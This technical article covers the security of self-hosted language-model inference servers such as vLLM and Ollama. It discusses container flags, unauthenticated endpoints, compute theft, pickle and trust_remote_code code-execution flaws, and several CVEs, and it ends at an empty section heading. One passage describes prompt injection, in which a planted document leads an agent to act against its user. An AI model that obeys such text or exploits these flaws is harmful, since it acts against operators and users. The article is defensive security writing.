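# Security of self-hosted inference processes: privileges, changeable model files and credentials within an agent's reach

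## What runs when a model is self-hosted

Self-hosting a language model means running it on machines the user controls instead of calling a provider's service over the internet. The model is a set of files, the largest of which hold the weights, the numbers that training produced. To use the model, a program has to read these files into memory, accept prompts and compute replies. That running program, with its worker processes, is the inference process. The software it runs is an inference engine, and open-source examples include vLLM, SGLang, LMDeploy and Ollama.

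An operating system treats an inference process like any other server program. The process has a user account, opens files and network ports, and usually has a password or an access token. The harm an intruder can do through it therefore depends largely on ordinary system administration: what the process may read and change, whether its model files can change after they have been checked, and which other systems it can log in to. Access to other systems matters more when the model works as an agent, meaning that a program connects it to tools such as a shell or a browser and lets it act over several steps.

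### The example command

A single command is enough to start such a server. vLLM's *Using Docker* gives this one, apart from the order of the options, for a machine with Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the model's arithmetic:

```
docker run --runtime nvidia --gpus all \
    --env "HF_TOKEN=$HF_TOKEN" \
    -p 8000:8000 \
    --ipc=host \
    -v ~/.cache/huggingface:/root/.cache/huggingface \
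    vllm/vllm-openai:latest \
    --model Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B
```

Docker is software for running containers. A container is a process with its own view of files, network and other processes, although it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine around it (the host). It starts from an image, a package of files that here includes vLLM and the libraries it depends on. Taken in order, the parts of the command do the following:

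- `--runtime nvidia --gpus all` gives the container access to every Nvidia GPU on the host.
- `--env "HF_TOKEN=$HF_TOKEN"` copies in the user's access token for Hugging Face, the company whose Hub stores the model files.
- `-p 8000:8000` connects port 8000 on the host to port 8000 in the container, where the server listens.
- `--ipc=host` opens the host's shared memory to the container, because vLLM's processes pass data to each other through shared memory.
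- `-v ~/.cache/huggingface:/root/.cache/huggingface` makes a folder from the user's home directory appear inside the container, so that downloaded models outlive it.
- `vllm/vllm-openai:latest` names the image and, after the colon, a tag whose content the publisher can replace.
- `--model Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B` names a publisher and one of its models, without fixing a version.

On Linux, every process runs as a user, and that user's identity determines which files the process may open. Root is the administrator's account, which ordinary file permissions do not restrict. The `/root` in the cache path is that account's home directory, and vLLM's image for Nvidia GPUs runs as root unless the operator chooses another user. Root has less power inside a container than on the host because Docker withholds most of the administrator's special privileges by default.

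An environment variable is a named piece of text that a process receives when it starts. The command line copies one such variable, `HF_TOKEN`, from the user's session into the container, where code running in the server can read it.

Docker separates containers using two features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give each container its own list of processes and its own network connections, and control groups limit the memory and processor time it can use. Most of the flags in the example undo a little of that separation, because a model server needs a GPU to run fast and a port to receive requests. The running container is therefore more open than the word "container" suggests, and anyone assessing it has to read the flags.

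### From a model name to loaded weights

When the container starts, vLLM has only the model's name, `Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B`. According to vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face*, it uses the name to look for `config.json`, a small file that describes the model. If the name matches a folder on disk, vLLM reads the file there. Otherwise it checks the local cache of earlier downloads, and if the file isn't there either, it downloads it from the Hub, using `HF_TOKEN` to authenticate. One field in the file gives the model's architecture, which vLLM uses to pick the matching Python class from a registry in its own source code. Some models also need Python code from the publisher's repository, which vLLM runs only if the operator has turned on `trust_remote_code`.

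The next download is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, numbered fragments that are often shorter than a word. The weights follow. vLLM uses a format called safetensors for them when it is available and otherwise falls back to an older format from PyTorch, the numerical library vLLM is built on. All these files are artifacts, a term that covers anything an operator fetches to run a model, including the container image.

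Each download also has a revision, a concept from Git, the version-control system behind the Hub's model repositories. A commit is one saved state of a repository. Git computes its identifier, the commit hash, from the commit's contents, which include the hash of the previous commit, so the identifier fixes both the files and their history. A branch is a name that points to a commit, and Git's documentation creates one by writing the commit's hash into a small text file. When the owner adds a commit to the `main` branch, the hash in the file changes and `main` then refers to the new commit. A tag is also a name for a commit. By convention it stays on the same commit, but the repository's owner can delete it and create another with the same name. Red Hat's *All server arguments* says that vLLM's revision settings for the tokenizer and the model's code accept a branch, a tag or a commit identifier,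 and that the default version applies if the operator gives none.

The cache directory keeps a local copy of this arrangement. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, every repository gets a folder with three main parts. `blobs` holds the files, each under a name derived from its content. `snapshots` has one subfolder per commit, with links to those files. `refs` records which commit a branch or tag pointed to at the last download. To find a file under `main`, a program reads the hash in `refs/main` and opens the snapshot of that name. If it is given a full commit hash, it skips the lookup. vLLM, Hugging Face's Python libraries and llama.cpp, another inference engine, all use this folder and layout, so the `-v` flag in the example gives the container a directory that other programs on the host may also read and write.

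vLLM keeps a second cache, for compiled code that speeds up the model. The example does not mount that one, so each new container compiles everything afresh.

Once the files are on disk, worker processes load them. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, there is one worker for each GPU in use. Inside each worker, a component called the model runner creates the model and loads its weights. Large models do not fit on one GPU, so vLLM splits the weights across several as it loads them. In an example from its documentation, a model of 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, or roughly 50 gigabytes on each of 16 GPUs. The example command does not turn on splitting, so a single worker does the computing even though `--gpus all` lets the container see every GPU in the machine.

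### From a prompt to an answer

Once the weights are in place, the server can take requests on port 8000. A request passes through three kinds of process:

1. The API server receives the request over HTTP, the protocol of the web. It turns the prompt into tokens and, for models that accept pictures or sound, loads the media that the request refers to.
2. The engine core decides which requests to run next. It also manages the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for text that the model has already processed.
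3. The workers run the model. Each pass through its layers yields the next token of every reply in progress, so a long answer takes many passes.

The API server turns the finished tokens back into text and streams it to the client. By vLLM's count, a server that spreads one model over four GPUs has six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers. A server that holds four copies of the model on eight GPUs has 17, including an extra coordinator. "The inference process" is therefore shorthand for a group of processes that communicate over sockets and shared memory.

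An optional tool server lets the model call tools through the API. According to vLLM's *Security*, no tool server is active unless the operator configures one. The built-in demonstration offers a web browser and a Python interpreter. The interpreter runs the model's code in a separate Docker container, but that container has no network isolation by default and may be able to reach the host's network.

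### Where the agent's program runs

More commonly, the tools are in a separate program. A model only produces text. When the text contains a request to run a command or open a web page, the agent's program carries out the request and puts the result into the next prompt. To vLLM, this program is an ordinary client. The program can run in three places.

An agent on the same machine as the model server calls port 8000 on the host. It may well run under the account of the user who started the container with `docker run`, in which case it can read that user's files, including the model cache.

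An agent in a neighbouring container can reach the model server by name if both containers are on the same user-created network, as Docker explains. Containers on such a network can reach all of each other's ports, whether or not the ports are published with `-p`, according to Docker's *Port publishing and mapping*.

Elsewhere, on a laptop or another server, the program has to come in through the published port.

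A shell command that the model requests runs with the rights of the agent's program, on that program's machine. The container around vLLM does not confine the command. Even if an operator has locked down the model server, an agent running next to it may still have full access to a developer's home directory.

### Who can supply hostile input

Four parties can feed such a deployment something harmful, and each reaches a different part of it.

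A **client** is anyone who can send requests to the API server. The example command may let many people do so, because the flag `-p 8000:8000` names no address and Docker therefore opens the port on every network address of the host. According to Docker, this happens even if the operator has set UFW, a common Linux firewall tool, to block the port. Using `-p 127.0.0.1:8000:8000` instead would limit access to the host itself. The example also sets no API key, and a key would protect only certain paths. The endpoints that vLLM lists as working without a key include `/invocations`, which runs the model, and `/pause`, which halts generation for everybody. A client chooses the prompt, the request's settings and, with some models, web addresses from which the server will fetch images.

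The publisher of an artifact doesn't need access to the operator's network, because the operator's machine downloads the files. Publishers supply the weights, configuration, tokenizer and code, the container image, and adapters, which are small files that modify a model's behaviour. Anyone who takes over a publisher's account can supply files in the same way.

**Someone who writes a document that an agent reads** needs even less. A web page, e-mail or bug report enters the model's prompt as text, which may contain instructions meant for the model. In an attack called prompt injection, these instructions make the model act against its user's wishes. The attacker has no account on the server and may not know which model will read the page. The possible damage depends on the agent's tools. The vLLM project raises the same concern about its own Python interpreter, since hostile text can influence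 the code the model writes.

The last is the **neighbour on the internal network**, which may be another container, another server, or an attacker who already controls one of them. Inference engines have internal channels that their developers meant only for trusted machines. PyTorch's channel for coordinating workers checks no credentials, encrypts nothing and accepts connections from anywhere. According to vLLM, this channel can listen on all network interfaces, even when the whole server runs on a single machine. In the example, Docker would shield the channel's port from the outside world, but not from the host or from other containers on the same network.

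These are roles, and one person can fill several. For example, an honest employee who pastes a stranger's document into a chat window is a client, and if the document contains hostile text, the employee also delivers that text to the model.

### How to read a CVE entry

When researchers find a flaw in software of this kind, it usually receives a public identifier called a CVE number, such as CVE-2025-46570 for a flaw in vLLM. The number consists of a year and a serial number and doesn't indicate how serious the flaw is. The CVE entry names the product and the affected versions, describes the cause and the effect, and often includes a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7 and above is high and 9 and above is critical.

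The score describes the flaw in general, so an operator has to read the rest of the entry to find what an attacker needs beforehand, which feature has to be on and what the attacker gains, and compare these with the actual deployment. CVE-2025-46570 concerns prefix caching, in which vLLM reuses stored results when two prompts begin with the same text, so the first token of the reply arrives sooner. An attacker who shares the server can therefore guess the beginning of someone else's prompt, send it, and learn from the delay whether the guess was right. In research that vLLM cites, timing distinguished reuse from no reuse almost perfectly with a shared beginning of only eight tokens (a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The attacker can learn other people's text this way but cannot run code or read files. The flaw hardly matters on a server with one user, but it matters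 much more to a company that serves competing customers from one process.

CVE entries record flaws, so they also generally omit risky defaults that developers chose on purpose. For example, vLLM describes PyTorch's open internal port as known and intentional behaviour. An operator who patches every listed CVE can still be running the example command with port 8000 open to the whole office.

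## Why attackers target the process more than the weights

An intruder who breaks into the server from the example command and copies the weights of Qwen3-0.6B has gained nothing, since Hugging Face gives the same file to everybody who asks. The access token, the users' prompts and the GPU are another matter. The argument that attackers will prefer the inference process to the weights generalises this observation. It has three premises:

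1. Anyone can download published weights, so stealing them gains little.
2. The process holds things that are not public: prompts, credentials, computing power and a place on the internal network.
3. Outsiders can often reach the process.

If all three claims are true, the process is a better target than the weights. The claim about weights is true of published models more or less by definition and doesn't apply to private ones. The claims about what the process holds and who can reach it need evidence, and two flaws that became public in 2026 provide some.

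### What a server's memory gives away

Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in Ollama. A client can upload a model file to an Ollama server and create a new model from it. The server can also quantize the model during this step, storing its weights with less precision to save memory. The file lists the size of each block of numbers it contains. According to *CVE-2026-7482 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, Ollama versions before 0.17.1 did not check these sizes against the file's actual length. If a listed size was larger than the data in the file, the server read past the data into neighbouring memory and wrote whatever it found there into the new model. The client could then have the server upload that model to a model download site, or registry, that the client controlled.

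The neighbouring memory is part of the heap, where a program keeps the data it is working on. In an inference server, this can include other users' conversations, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and the process's environment variables, with any keys in them. Cyera demonstrated the leak on a server where three people were using Llama 3.1, and the leaked data contained users' prompts, system prompts and environment variables. Anyone can download Llama 3.1, so everything of value in the demonstration came from the process rather than the weights.

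The attacker can't control what is next in memory, and the flaw doesn't let them run code. Cyera scores the flaw at 9.1. Echo, which assigned the CVE number, scores it at 8.8 on version 4.0 of the scoring system, with a high loss of confidentiality and availability but no loss of integrity.

An agent makes the leak worse because it sends the files it opens and the output of its commands to the model as prompts, which pass through the server's memory. Cyera researcher Dor Attias, quoted by The Hacker News, says engineers often connect Ollama to coding tools such as Claude Code, and that all the tool outputs then end up in the heap. An attacker who can't get into a developer's laptop may still be able to read parts of its files from the model server.

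Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama shared a fix on 25 February. A day later Cyera warned that users would not see the urgency of an update not labelled as a security patch. The CVE entry appeared only in May, so operators who relied on CVE lists had no notice of the flaw for about two months.

The best evidence on whether thieves use what they find in prompts comes from commercial services. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The campaign revealed a breach or misuse, and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, disconnected three of them. The campaign did not test self-hosted servers, but people put much the same things into their prompts there.

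### Theft of computing power

Computing power is the easiest thing to steal from a model server, because the thief only has to send requests. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that Pillar Security set up decoy servers, called honeypots, to attract attackers. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day.

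Pillar traced a campaign to a business in which one group of machines scanned for open model servers, another tested whether they worked, and a marketplace called silver.inc resold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the regular price. Attempts on a server began within hours of it appearing in the results of Shodan or Censys, two search engines for internet-connected devices. The usual targets included Ollama servers without a login and OpenAI-compatible servers on port 8000, the kind the example command starts.

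The owner of such a server pays for the hardware and electricity, and sometimes probably for another company's models as well. In an article contributed to The Hacker News, the security firm Intruder says that 518 of the models on the Ollama servers it scanned were wrappers around well-known models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A stranger who uses one of these may be spending money through the owner's key without seeing it.

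The evidence that attackers want a place on the internal network is weaker. Pillar noticed a separate campaign against servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools such as file systems and databases. By the end of January 2026, it made up 60 per cent of the attack traffic. The honeypots recorded reconnaissance, from which Pillar infers that the attackers were preparing to move deeper into networks. *Silent Brothers*, from the security company SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, adds that many exposed servers are on home connections. Websites tend to trust home IP addresses, so SentinelLABS assesses that attackers could pass traffic through these servers to look like an ordinary household.

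### A video that runs code

The Ollama flaw allowed outsiders to read from the process. A flaw in vLLM, CVE-2026-22778, allowed them to take it over.

For models that accept video, a client can send vLLM the URL of a video to fetch. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the attack combined two bugs. In the first, vLLM responded to an invalid image by sending the client its image library's error message, which contained an address in the server's memory. The second was in a JPEG 2000 decoder that vLLM reaches through the libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg. A crafted file made the decoder write past the end of its heap buffer.

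Overwriting memory helps an attacker much more if they know where things are, so operating systems place a program's memory at random addresses. According to NVD, the leaked address cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8. A wrong guess usually crashes the process, so an attack that would be hopeless without the leak may be practical with it.

The result was remote code execution, meaning an outsider's code ran on the server with whatever rights the process had. A default vLLM server requires no login, and setting an API key did not stop the attack, which also worked through `/invocations`. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8. It affected only servers running a video model, on versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. The example command loads a text model, so the attack would have failed against that server.

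The overflow was in the JPEG 2000 decoder, not in vLLM's code. Red Hat, which sells products that contain vLLM, says the attack depends on this separate flaw, CVE-2025-9951. It rates the vLLM flaw Critical and offers no workaround that meets its own standards, so the remaining fix is to update. Operators who served a video model were running the decoder on files from strangers, even though they hadn't chosen the inference engine for that feature.

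### What vLLM's API key leaves open

The attack through `/invocations` was possible because vLLM's API key protects only the paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. Some functions exist both inside and outside this area. A client needs the key for `/v1/score` and `/v1/rerank`, for instance, but can call `/score` and `/rerank` without it. vLLM's documentation lists these ways in, among others:

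| Way in | When it exists | Does the key protect it? | What a caller can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/v1/chat/completions` | with chat models | yes, if the operator has set a key | run the model |
| `/invocations` | by default | no | run the model |
| `/pause`, `/abort_requests` | with models that generate text | no | halt the server's work or cancel requests |
| `/update_weights` | with models that generate text | no | change the model's weights |
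| `/collective_rpc` | only in development mode | no | run arbitrary methods on the engine |
| gRPC port, a second interface for other programs | only if the operator turns it on | no | run the model, pause it, start configured weight updates or shut down a managed engine |

The project tells operators not to rely on the key alone. It recommends a reverse proxy, a server in front of vLLM that forwards only requests for listed paths. Plugins can add paths, which are open unless the plugin has its own login or the path falls in the protected area.

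PyTorch's open coordination port is only one of the unprotected connections between vLLM's processes. When a deployment spans several machines, all communication between them is insecure by default, including exchanges of partial results and transfers of the KV cache. vLLM computes the KV cache from users' prompts, so this traffic is sensitive even if nobody tampers with it. KV cache transfers do at least default to the address 127.0.0.1, which other machines can't reach.

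vLLM's remedy is an isolated network for the machines and a firewall that blocks every incoming connection except those to the API port. Operators who follow this advice keep these channels away from the internet, and the remaining danger comes from someone who already controls a machine on the isolated network.

Ollama has no option to set an API key. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) traces requests for one back to October 2023. In September 2024 a contributor submitted working code for a login, but Ollama's founder declined it and suggested a proxy. The maintainers want Ollama to focus on serving models over HTTP and leave access control to established proxy software, which works well if someone installs it. LeakIX, which scans the internet for exposed systems, calls this negligence. It points to the database MongoDB, which also used to ship without a login. In January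 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and the company eventually changed the default.

LeakIX's strongest argument is that if a server has no login, anyone who can reach it can try each new bug as soon as it becomes known. The Ollama memory leak, which became public three months after LeakIX wrote this, was such a bug.

### What a permitted client can do

A login keeps strangers out, but the clients it admits to a shared server may have no reason to trust one another. vLLM does not isolate clients who share a process. For example, a client may attach an identifier to a picture so that the server can recognise it later. If two clients use the same identifier for different pictures, they share one cache entry, so a client who deliberately reuses another's identifier gets answers about the other client's picture.

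Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, went looking for failures between clients. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching what breaks. Their tool, GRIEF, varies the timing and combination of whole groups of requests, because the bugs they were after appear only when valid requests overlap. They ran it for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang with a small Qwen model and report 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers have confirmed ten, and two have CVE numbers. (The breakdown by type adds up to 13.)

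Seven of the findings involved corrupted shared state or broken isolation between requests, and developers confirmed all seven. Zhao and colleagues studied one in detail, using maths problems with known answers. An attacking request disturbed the KV cache, and another user received a fluent, well-formatted but wrong reply. Without the attacking request, the reply was stable, whether the problem ran alone or beside a harmless request. The attacker had no control over the error. When the researchers replaced the attacking text with unrelated text, the corrupted reply was identical bit for bit.

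In another experiment, one attacker starved the other users of a vLLM server. Before the attack, 3,618 requests from eight clients completed, with a median wait of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. The attacker then sent valid requests one at a time for 47 minutes, during which only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no error, and speeds returned to normal as soon as the attacker stopped. In SGLang, GRIEF took about two minutes to find a combination of individually valid requests that crashed the server.

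None of these clients stole a secret or gained control of the machine, so the study is only weak evidence that the process holds anything worth stealing. It matters more to a company that sells several customers access to the same server, because a proxy that authenticated every client correctly would still let all of these requests through.

### How many servers outsiders can reach

SentinelLABS and Censys produced the largest count of exposed servers, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in January. They scanned the internet for Ollama over 293 days and recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. They saw 36 per cent of the hosts only once. Another 13 per cent appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for almost 76 per cent of all observations. SentinelLABS describes a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts.

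Using a stricter test, LeakIX counted 12,269 Ollama servers in February 2026 that were open on the internet at the time and had no authentication, so anyone could list and run their models. Many were on rented machines, including 1,686 at Amazon's cloud service and 1,004 at the hosting company Hetzner.

Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports a third figure, from the company Mysterium VPN. Its researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026. Of these, 2 per cent, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires credentials before the server answers a web request. Some of the others may still have had a login page inside the application, so the figure does not mean that 36,000 servers were open to everyone.

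Much of the gap between 175,108 and 12,269 probably arises because SentinelLABS and Censys counted every host they saw over almost ten months, including machines that were online for only an afternoon. Home connections also change addresses now and then, so one computer can count as several hosts. LeakIX's figure is much closer to the persistent core of 23,000 hosts, at about half its size.

Scanners also check different ports. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier study, found about 10,600 servers, and over a quarter were not on Ollama's usual port, so a scan of that port alone would have missed them. Counts also depend on how well a scanner recognises the software. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the blogger insecurestack repeated a Shodan query that had returned 1,139 Ollama servers in September 2025 and got more than 25,000 in April 2026. Part of the rise came from Shodan's improved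 ability to recognise Ollama, but the two counts aren't enough to work out how much. Cyera gives no method for its estimate of about 300,000 servers, so it is hard to compare with other counts.

Cyera also says that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default. According to NVD and SentinelLABS, however, it accepts connections only from its own machine until someone changes a setting. LeakIX plausibly explains why so many people change it. They want to use the model from a second computer, follow a short guide and move on. If so, exposure on this scale comes from a convenient setting combined with the lack of a login.

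### Why an exposed server is not yet a compromised one

An open port shows only that a scanner can connect to the server. The server may have no model loaded, or it may reject requests to run one. In Cisco's Shodan study of more than 1,100 Ollama servers, about 20 per cent were actively hosting models open to unauthorised access. When Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a connected model, 31 per cent answered.

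A server is compromised only if someone has used the opening to take data or gain control. LeakIX estimates that roughly 1,000 of the 12,269 servers it counted ran versions with an old flaw, CVE-2024-37032, that lets an outsider run code. Those servers were easy to take over, but their version numbers don't show whether anyone did.

The closest thing to evidence of actual misuse is a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* reports that Rapid7 found 7,675 exposed Ollama servers. On 4,209 of them (54.8 per cent), the model names contained traces that Rapid7 interprets as signs of unauthorised activity. If this reading is right, strangers had misused the service on those servers, but that doesn't show they could run their own code on the machines.

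SentinelLABS also reports that over 48 per cent of its hosts advertise tool calling, and it rates the combination of tools and missing logins as the most severe risk it found. The share of exposed servers with working tools behind them is probably lower, because the figure is based on the servers' advertised capabilities and the agent program that would carry out the requests is often on another machine. An outsider who queries such a server may get back only a text request to run a command. However, SentinelLABS also saw configurations that suggest search over private documents.

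A server that requires a login isn't necessarily safe. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) describes a test by the security company Wiz. LiteLLM is a gateway that sits in front of models and holds the keys to paid providers. Of 3,074 exposed gateways, 294 accepted the sample administrator key, which exposed those provider keys. A survey that only checks whether a server requires a password would count all 294 as protected.

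### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The argument is strongest for an organisation that runs a published model on a server shared by many people or agents. A thief gains nothing by stealing weights that are already public, but the prompts and keys may be very valuable.

Private weights are an exception, because an attacker may want the weights themselves. A company may have spent months fine-tuning a model (training it further on its own data), and a competitor would like to have the result. LeakIX found such models on some of the exposed Ollama servers, where an outsider can copy them with the same upload function that was used to send out stolen memory in CVE-2026-7482. The thief still reaches the weights through the process, so an operator who wants to protect them has to secure the server that loads them, however well the stored files are protected.

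An attacker gains little by stealing public weights but may still want to change them. A server's users rely on its copy of the model, so an attacker who alters that copy can change the answers they get or the actions their agents take. vLLM's unprotected `/update_weights` path is one possible route, and insecurestack notes that outsiders can alter what a model does on an exposed Ollama server. Attackers can also tamper with files before an operator downloads them, and some model files run code when a program loads them.

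No one seems to have compared how often attackers target the process with how often they target the weights. Pillar's honeypots were open model servers, so they could record attacks on such servers but not the theft of private weights from a storage bucket. The evidence supports the claim that, for published models, the process offers more to steal than the weights do, and that many processes are within attackers' reach.

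Attackers have much less access to Ollama on a laptop where it accepts connections only from the machine itself. A stranger on the internet can't send it a prompt or a crafted model file. Hostile input can still come from a model's publisher, whoever wrote a web page that an agent reads or, in principle, whoever controls the software's updates. The security firm Striga found that Ollama's Windows version did not check an update's signature before installing it. Combined with a second flaw, this would let an attacker who controlled the update server's replies run code every time the user logged in. Gaining that control is much harder than finding an open port, because the attacker must get between the laptop and its updates. According to The Hacker News, Striga reported both flaws on 27 January 2026 and published them after 90 days, when they were still unpatched.

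## Model files that run code when they are loaded

Loading a model can run a stranger's code, even in an engine that accepts no outside connections. This can happen in three ways. A weight file in Python's pickle format can contain instructions that run while Python reads it. The repository can include ordinary Python files, which the engine runs if the operator allows it. Finally, a file that contains only data can include a malformed value that triggers a bug in the engine. Each needs its own defence, so an operator who has dealt with pickle files may still be exposed to the other two.

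### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in way to save objects to a file. Python objects can be much more complicated than a table of numbers, so a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding them. A programmer can use a method named `__reduce__` to specify a function that Python calls when it rebuilds an object. The function can be almost anything, including one that runs a shell command, and Python calls it before the engine uses any weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on malicious pickle-based models that stole credentials or opened reverse shells, which are connections that give an attacker a command line on the victim's machine.

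PyTorch's older weight format relies on pickle, and PyTorch's `weights_only` option restricts what a pickle file may rebuild. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025), vLLM loaded downloaded weights with this option off, which was the default. vLLM's developers then turned it on. Three months later, GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) reported that the option did not solve the problem in PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, so an operator who had updated vLLM but kept an older PyTorch was still vulnerable.

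### Python code in the repository

A configuration file can describe a model built from standard parts. A new part, such as a new way to encode the position of each word, needs its own code. The engine's developers may eventually add it. Until then, publishers put their own Python files in the repository, and users turn on `trust_remote_code` to run them.

When the setting is on, the loading library imports files such as `modeling_*.py`, which runs the code in them. That code has the same rights as any other Python code in the process. The repository for DeepSeek-R1, a well-known model, contains a Python configuration file of this kind, so the mechanism isn't limited to obscure publishers.

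The setting's name is a fairly accurate warning, but many people misread it. Siddiq and colleagues examined about 600 developer discussions and found that some users thought the setting only allowed the library to load metadata. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model.

### Malformed data

The third route needs no code in the repository. GGUF is a file format that llama.cpp, Ollama and LocalAI (another program for running models locally) can all load. Its header gives the number of metadata entries, the length of each piece of text and the dimensions of each tensor, a block of weights. The loader uses these numbers to reserve memory and copy data. If a number is wrong and the loader doesn't check it, the loader can read or write outside that memory, as in the Ollama memory leak, CVE-2026-7482.

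The consequences of a bad length depend partly on the programming language. In llama.cpp, which uses C and C++, it can corrupt memory and may let an attacker take control. Ollama uses Go, which checks for out-of-bounds accesses while the program runs, so the same mistake usually causes a crash.

Some metadata is hard to classify as either data or code, such as the chat template included in many model files. This is a short text, written in the Jinja2 template language, that arranges a conversation into a prompt. llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, used to process these templates without a sandbox. A malicious template could therefore run code on the server, even though the file looked like a plain set of weights (CVE-2024-34359).

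### What safetensors prevents

A safetensors file consists of a header in JSON, a common text format for structured data, followed by the weights as plain numbers. The format has no instructions for rebuilding objects and no way to name a function for Python to call, so loading the weights cannot run code the way loading a pickle file can.

The safetensors format does not protect against malicious code in the repository, because that code is in separate files. A publisher can supply the weights as safetensors and put a malicious Python file next to them.

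Safetensors only partly protects against malformed data. Its simple format leaves fewer places for mistakes, but a loader still has to read sizes from the header and check them. The configuration, tokenizer and chat template are outside the weight file, and one of the vLLM flaws described below came from a single line in `config.json`. GGUF files also contain data rather than Python objects, yet researchers have found many flaws in the programs that read them.

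Only 6.6 per cent of models have adopted safetensors, according to a figure cited by Siddiq and colleagues. The figure counts all models equally, regardless of popularity, so it is a poor guide to the share of downloads. Still, an operator can't assume that a model uses safetensors and has to check the repository's file list.

### How trust_remote_code failed in vLLM

Several versions of vLLM could run code from a model repository even with `trust_remote_code` off, as it is in the example command. An operator could reasonably have assumed that this setting would prevent it.

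The first of these failures became public in 2025. A model's `config.json` can contain an entry called `auto_map`, which specifies where the loading library can find the model's Python class. In CVE-2025-66448, one of vLLM's configuration classes ran the code this entry pointed to, even if the caller had explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to false. Debian's *CVE-2025-66448* explains that the entry could point to a second repository. An operator might find nothing suspicious in the first repository and still run malicious code from the second. vLLM 0.11.1 fixed the flaw.

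CVE-2026-22807 was broader because it was not limited to one configuration class. When choosing a model's class, vLLM followed `auto_map` without checking the setting. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026), the attacker's code ran when the server started, before it handled any requests, so the attacker didn't need API access and only had to influence the repository or local folder from which vLLM loaded the model. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 (*GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr*, 2026).

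The developers fixed that code path, but two others remained. The vLLM files that implement the NemotronVL and KimiK25 models each loaded a component with `trust_remote_code=True` hardcoded, which overrode the operator's setting for that component. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* also scores this flaw at 8.8 and says it mainly affects deployments that load one of these two model families. More deployments may be exposed than this suggests, because the publisher of a model writes the architecture field in `config.json`. An attacker could presumably label a malicious repository as a Kimi model, whatever the repository's name.

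This flaw seems to have two CVE numbers. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), published on 27 March, describes the same two files under CVE-2026-27893 and lists every release from 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 as affected. Two months later, *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, named only version 0.14.1. Someone running 0.16.0 who read only the later entry could easily have thought they were safe.

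CVE-2026-41523 has a different cause. Some cross-encoders, which are models that compare two texts, name an activation function in `config.json`. vLLM applies this mathematical function to the model's output. vLLM checked that the name belonged to PyTorch's own modules, then imported whatever it referred to. The check was an `assert` statement, which Python removes when it runs in optimised mode. In that mode, vLLM would import and call whatever the model's publisher had named.

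Corgea's *vLLM*, a reprint of the project's advisory by a security company, lists three conditions for an attack:

- the victim loads a malicious model
- Python runs in optimised mode
- the model is a cross-encoder

The attack doesn't require `trust_remote_code`, so operators shouldn't rely on leaving it off as a defence. The advisory's fix is an ordinary `if` statement that raises an error, because Python keeps `if` statements in every mode. The advisory also warns that about 20 places in vLLM call the same import function, which does no checking itself.

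The affected versions, according to NVD and OSV, were:

| Flaw | Condition | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22807 | an attacker can influence the model's repository or folder | from 0.10.1, before 0.14.0 | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-4944 | the model loads as NemotronVL or KimiK25 | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-41523 | cross-encoder model, Python in optimised mode | before 0.22.0 | 0.22.0 |

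An operator who updated to 0.14.0 in January 2026 to fix the first flaw was therefore still exposed to the other two. Only versions 0.22.0 and later have all three fixes.

There is little evidence that anyone has exploited these flaws. Glexia's copy of the CVE-2026-27893 record includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment on the day the advisory came out, so it would have missed any later attack.

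The failures involving `trust_remote_code` have a common cause. vLLM has to pass the setting along and check it at every place that might load code from a repository, and the operator sees no difference if the developers forget one. Switching the setting off is still worthwhile, but it doesn't isolate the repository's code the way a separate machine would.

### Repository code on five model hubs

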